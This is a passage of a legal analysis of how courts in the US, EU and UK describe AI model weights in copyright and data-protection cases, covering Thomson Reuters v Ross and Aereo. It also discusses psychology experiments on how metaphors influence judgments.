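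### Changes to the European definition

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that an EU body had passed to a consultant with codes in place of the writers' names. It held that such coded information can be personal data for an organisation that can link the codes to people, but not necessarily for everyone else. The ruling is little help to a company whose model outputs a name with an address, because the reader needs no code to identify the person.

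In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to go further and amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB also counts the means available to other people. If the draft became law, a firm that only hosted a model's weights could argue that they were not personal data in its hands, even though a determined user might extract Vogt's address from them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the change because it would narrow the definition.

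## How the choice of description affects the outcome

The law would treat Hanna Vogt's address differently in Hamburg, Brussels and California, partly because officials there described the same kind of weights differently. Many lawyers think nobody should have to describe the weights at all. On this functional view, the law governs what people do and how it affects others, and leaves the inside of the machine to engineers.

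### The case for ignoring the mechanism

Under the functional view, the law should treat neural networks according to their effects, just as a speed limit applies to petrol and electric cars alike because either can kill a pedestrian. If two chatbots give customers the same answers and reduce authors' sales by the same amount, it would be odd for only one developer to owe damages because its network happens to hold text in a form that looks more like storage. Rules about mechanism also become outdated quickly, because a company that knows which design is lawful can switch to it without changing anything that matters to authors. Judges are used to working out who copied what, why, and who lost money, but not to interpreting weights.

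*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) is the best American precedent for this view. Aereo sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. It gave each viewer a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording so that it could argue that viewers, not Aereo, were showing themselves the programmes. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three. Justice Breyer compared the service to cable television, which Congress had brought under copyright in 1976, and asked "why should any of these technological differences matter?"

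Justice Scalia, dissenting in Aereo, called the majority's test an improvised "looks-like-cable-TV" standard. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The functional view has a weakness here. Breyer could set aside the antennas only by comparing the service to cable television, and a different comparison, such as Scalia's, would have favoured Aereo.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

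On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld one of the 2025 rulings against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

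Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from judgments. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

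Ross presented the appeal as a case about the future of legal AI. Montgomery-Reeves answered that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her view, the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross compared the two services in its advertisements and charged similar prices, and some law firms had switched. She noted that Ross's program was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judgments.

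She explained machine learning in a footnote as software that improves by analysing data, "effectively learning to recognize patterns". The phrase combines learning and pattern recognition, the two descriptions AI companies use most often to defend training, but it did not help Ross. A judge who takes a functional approach can use either description because the choice does not affect the ruling.

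In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the District of Delaware, left fair use to a jury, partly because the parties disagreed about what the program had done with the headnotes. He thought the copying would be transformative if the program had only studied their language patterns to learn how to find quotations in judgments, but not if Ross had used them to get the program to reproduce the editors' drafting. In 2025 he revised parts of that opinion and decided the question himself. *ai training copyright infringement and fair use thomson reuters v ross* (2025) quotes him as looking instead at the "broad purpose and character of Ross's use", which was to build a competitor. Ross won on the nature of the work and the amount taken, but lost on purpose and market effect.

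In the same case about the same program, the result changed when Judge Bibas stopped asking what the program had learned. But he also changed his mind about the headnotes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how he described the program. He came to see an editor who picks out a point of law as like a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble. That metaphor, which was about the human work, probably helped Thomson Reuters more than any description of AI did.

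The functional approach also needs descriptions, because someone has to say what the use was. Ross asked whether fair use protects "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. That description was accurate, but it was also accurate to say that Ross used a competitor's material to build a substitute. The use has a very different purpose from a headnote's if it is described as teaching a program to match questions with passages, but the same purpose if it is described as helping lawyers find the law. The court had a legal reason to prefer the broader description, since fair use takes account of market harm and Ross had set out to take Westlaw's customers.

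Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, takes the view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be put in only a few ways. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on Matthew Sag's website about the trial ruling, calls the ruling's line between generative and other AI murky, and asks why Ross's use differed from plagiarism detection or the scanning of libraries for analysis. The reasoning may not transfer easily to chatbots, because Ross competed with the one product it had copied, while a general chatbot competes slightly with many products.

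### Asking how easily a work comes out

Fair use arises only if a copy exists, and whether one exists is harder to determine by looking at effects. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt an ease-of-extraction test, which would be a functional way to decide whether a copy exists.

Lemley and Cooper show that the older cases courts can draw on support different conclusions. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court held that a wildflower garden could not have copyright because it was too changeable to be "fixed". Lemley and Cooper think this went too far, since people plan gardens from blueprints. Video games also change with every player, but courts have protected them because many sights and sounds recur each time. In *No Man's Sky*, the program generates each planet when a player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would say the planets already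 exist in the game. A model that prints a novel from a six-token prompt resembles a stored program, while one that needs thousands of attempts to produce it is closer to *No Man's Sky*.

A purely functional test fits poorly with existing American law, because courts have generally rejected the theory that a copy counts only if it communicates the work to somebody. Lemley and Cooper point out that treating weights as copies would expose companies that publish them to more liability than companies that keep them secret, since every download makes another copy. They see no policy reason for that difference. A court could also order the destruction of infringing copies, a remedy the *New York Times* has requested for OpenAI's models.

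A court that wanted to avoid these results could treat a copy that nobody can practically reach as too trivial to infringe. Courts have excused copying in films on similar grounds, for instance when a pinball machine appeared in the background of a scene. No court has applied this argument to a model, and an empirical study that Lemley and Cooper cite found that it usually fails. Fair use is more promising, because a copy that never leaves the weights may be as transformative as the training that produced it.

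### A test for descriptions

A reader can test whether a description decided a case by keeping the facts and the legal rule fixed and applying the rule to several true descriptions of the same model. If every description gives the same result, the choice between them was harmless. If the result changes, the description served as a legal reason, and the judge should justify the choice to the parties.

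Suppose a company offers a model for download. Its training data contained a famous song thousands of times and an obscure novel once. Given the song's title, the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of the lyric's 60 tokens, so sampling produces the whole lyric about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). A person would need to supply fewer than 2 bits beyond the title to recover the exact lyric. The model can give the name of the novel's hero and roughly what happens to him, but its predictions leave about 2.5 bits of uncertainty for each of the book's 100,000 tokens. Recovering the exact text would take about 31 kilobytes of extra information, the size of 5,000 words of plain text.

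For each description, the table shows how a judge who relied on it alone would probably rule on whether the weights are a copy of the lyric.

| True description of the model | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of numbers, none of which stands for a word of the song | Not a copy | Disputed | Not a copy |
| A function that makes the song's words almost certain, given its title | Copy | Copy | Probably a copy |
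| An assistant that hardly anyone asks for lyrics | Relevant to fair use only | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

In the United States and Britain, whether a model counts as a copy depends on whether it is described as numbers or by its function. In the EU, scholars disagree. In two of the three systems, the United States and the EU, a judge can defend starting from the function by citing the legislation. The American definition covers a work that someone can perceive "with the aid of a machine or device", so it doesn't matter that a reader could find no words in the file. EU law covers reproduction "in any form", so the format doesn't matter there either.

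Under the UK statute, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", but no English court has had to decide whether a model stores a lyric if its weights make each next word almost certain. Getty's claim failed because the weights were described as purely the product of learnt patterns, which would be equally true of a model that recites this song. If a judge applied that description to the lyric without explaining why patterns can't amount to storage, the choice of description would decide the case.

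The EU's mining exception also fails the test, because the same training run both found patterns in the lyric and left it recoverable from the weights. The directive's limit on keeping copies is a better basis for a ruling than either description. A company may keep the copies it makes for mining only as long as the mining requires them. A court could ask whether a working language model needs to hold the lyric, and experts could provide evidence by training smaller models without it.

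The outcome for the novel depends less on the description. The weights are not a copy of its text in any of the three systems, whether one describes the numbers, the function or the service. But two other true descriptions could change that. The first is that the model is a compressed representation of its training data in the information-theory sense. A judge who took "compressed" to mean recoverable would find a copy, and the 31 kilobytes show why that would be a mistake. The second is that the model is a product the company made by copying the whole novel. In Britain, that alone could make a model trained abroad an infringing copy, on the reading of the statute that Getty has taken to the Court of Appeal. The two sides there disagree about the rule, not the model, so evidence about the weights would not settle the dispute.

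The description of the copyrighted work can matter as much as the description of the model. If a model can produce a novel's hero in new scenes, with the same appearance, history and manner of speaking, the developer may face a claim about the character, as with Super Mario, even if none of the novel's sentences remain.

A perverse enough description might change any result, so the substitution test shows only that a ruling needs a reason at that point, not that it is wrong. For example, describing a printed book as ink on paper could suggest that it isn't a copy of a novel, but a reader can easily say why the ink doesn't matter. For neural networks, such a reason is often missing.

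A different answer at one stage of a case may not change the final result. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that the models contained compressed copies, but Anthropic still won on training because American courts consider fair use after copying. In the British patent case about music recommendations, the company lost the argument about whether its network was a program but still won the appeal. Descriptions affect the outcome most when no later stage remains, as in GEMA's claim about OpenAI's weights once the court had rejected the mining exception.

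### Whether the words caused the rulings

Judge Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren and Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison, yet both found training to be fair use. The comparison alone therefore did not decide the outcome. Chhabria's ruling depended on a lack of evidence of market harm. His rejection of the comparison could still matter in a later case, because it supported his view that competition from non-infringing books counts as market harm. An author with good sales data would probably do better before him than before Alsup.

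The evidence probably explains the different results in Munich and London better than the courts' descriptions of the models, even though the Munich court spoke of memorised lyrics and the London court of patterns. GEMA won its case after proving that simple prompts produced the songs, while Getty lost its claim after conceding that the model stored none of its photographs. If GEMA had made the same concession, the Munich court would have had no basis for finding that the weights contained the lyrics.

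A description can also affect a case before a judge writes anything, by shaping what the parties ask for. Getty's concession did this, and so did the artists' first, loosely worded compression claim against Stability AI. Smit remarks that to say the *Bartz* plaintiffs' own comparison with a human reader backfired would be an understatement. Lawyers make these choices, which affect the record that a judge can use.

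A court's written reasons are weak evidence of whether a description affected its ruling. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn reported an experiment in which 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The irrelevant facts had a large effect on the decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. A metaphor in an opinion may therefore have had no influence on the ruling, and a metaphor in a lawyer's brief may have influenced the ruling even if the opinion doesn't repeat it.

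### Experiments on metaphors

Psychologists have tested the influence of metaphors more directly. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. The report described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it, but gave both groups the same statistics. In one experiment, about seven in ten of the beast group proposed more policing and punishment, compared with just over half of the virus group. Most participants said the statistics had influenced them, and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

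Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the design in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and reported the effect again with an updated measure. Revising a measure after a failed replication makes a finding less convincing, even when there is a good reason for the revision. An earlier review by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments comparing metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using metaphor and people's attitudes. An effect that small could decide an evenly balanced case but would rarely outweigh strong evidence.

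Experiments about AI suggest that the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people plan a task with a chatbot introduced as resembling, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote all the replies without knowing which introduction each person had seen. People rated the chatbot higher afterwards when the metaphor had implied less competence, but in a follow-up study they were more eager to try a chatbot when the metaphor implied more. A company that describes its model as a brilliant student may therefore attract customers and then disappoint them.

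A study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, also from 2020, is closer to the legal question. Participants read about an AI system that had helped to make a portrait sold by Christie's for $432,000. Some descriptions presented the system as a tool, and others as an agent. The wording changed how people divided credit and responsibility among the humans involved, such as the artist and the system's developers. Judges make similar decisions when they ask whether the user, the developer or the person who wrote the training data is responsible for an output.

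Irrelevant information can affect judges' decisions, even though judges are trained, hear both sides and have to give reasons. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a plainly meritless motion, which claimed that the case was worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. Those judges awarded about 29% less on average than the others.

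No published experiment appears to have given judges competing descriptions of a neural network. To compare the effect of the description with the effect of the model reproducing the work, a good experiment would vary each separately and keep the case file the same. It would also have to be larger than the study of 32 judges. Detecting a shift as big as the one in the first crime experiment would take more than 100 judges in each group, and a smaller shift would take many more.

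### Whether any description is neutral

Murray argues in *AI Pirated my Art and Birthed Infringing Works* that copyright analysis of generative AI has become "enslaved" to inaccurate metaphors, and that these metaphors drive the results. In his view, the US Copyright Office came close to treating AI tools as human authors, while artists chose words such as "collage" and "theft" because they match the legal idea of infringement. But Murray wrote in January 2025, before any of the main rulings on generative AI training. Those rulings fit his claim about how people argue better than his claim that metaphors drive the results. He concedes that nobody can discuss the technology without metaphors, so he proposes correcting the most misleading ones.

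Smit thinks metaphors may influence judges without their noticing, and that comparisons with the brain are especially risky. A car is a useful comparison because most people understand cars. Neither brains nor neural networks are well understood, and when a lawyer uses one to explain the other, listeners may stop noticing that it is a comparison. He adds that what counts as a metaphor depends on a person's beliefs. Some Dutch speakers reserve *scheppen*, "to create", for God and consider it figurative when used for artists. Many artists use the word literally of themselves and object when somebody applies it to AI.

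Technical-sounding words have the same problem. "A file of numbers" is accurate and free of imagery, but in the lyric example it favours the developer, just as "compressed copy" favours the songwriter. Even "training" began as a comparison with teaching. A description can be neutral only with respect to a particular rule, and only if replacing it with another true description would not change the result.

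In *Berkey v. Third Avenue Railway* (1926), a passenger hurt while leaving a New York tram sued the parent of the company that ran the line. Lawyers argued over whether the subsidiary was an "alias" or a "dummy" of the parent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that metaphors in law need close watching because, "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it". He told judges to return to the legal term they had to define. In that case, they had to decide whether the parent had itself operated the tram. For a neural network, the term may be "fixed", "reproduction" or "storing", and each requires different evidence about the model.

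Legislators could also avoid the problem by using a legal fiction. Smit distinguishes metaphors, which people may come to believe, from legal fictions, which everyone knows to be untrue. For example, American copyright law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write. Congress or Parliament could likewise provide that a model counts as a copy of any work that users can extract with reasonable effort, or that only outputs count as copies. Judges would still need evidence about extraction, but they would no longer have to decide what the weights really are.
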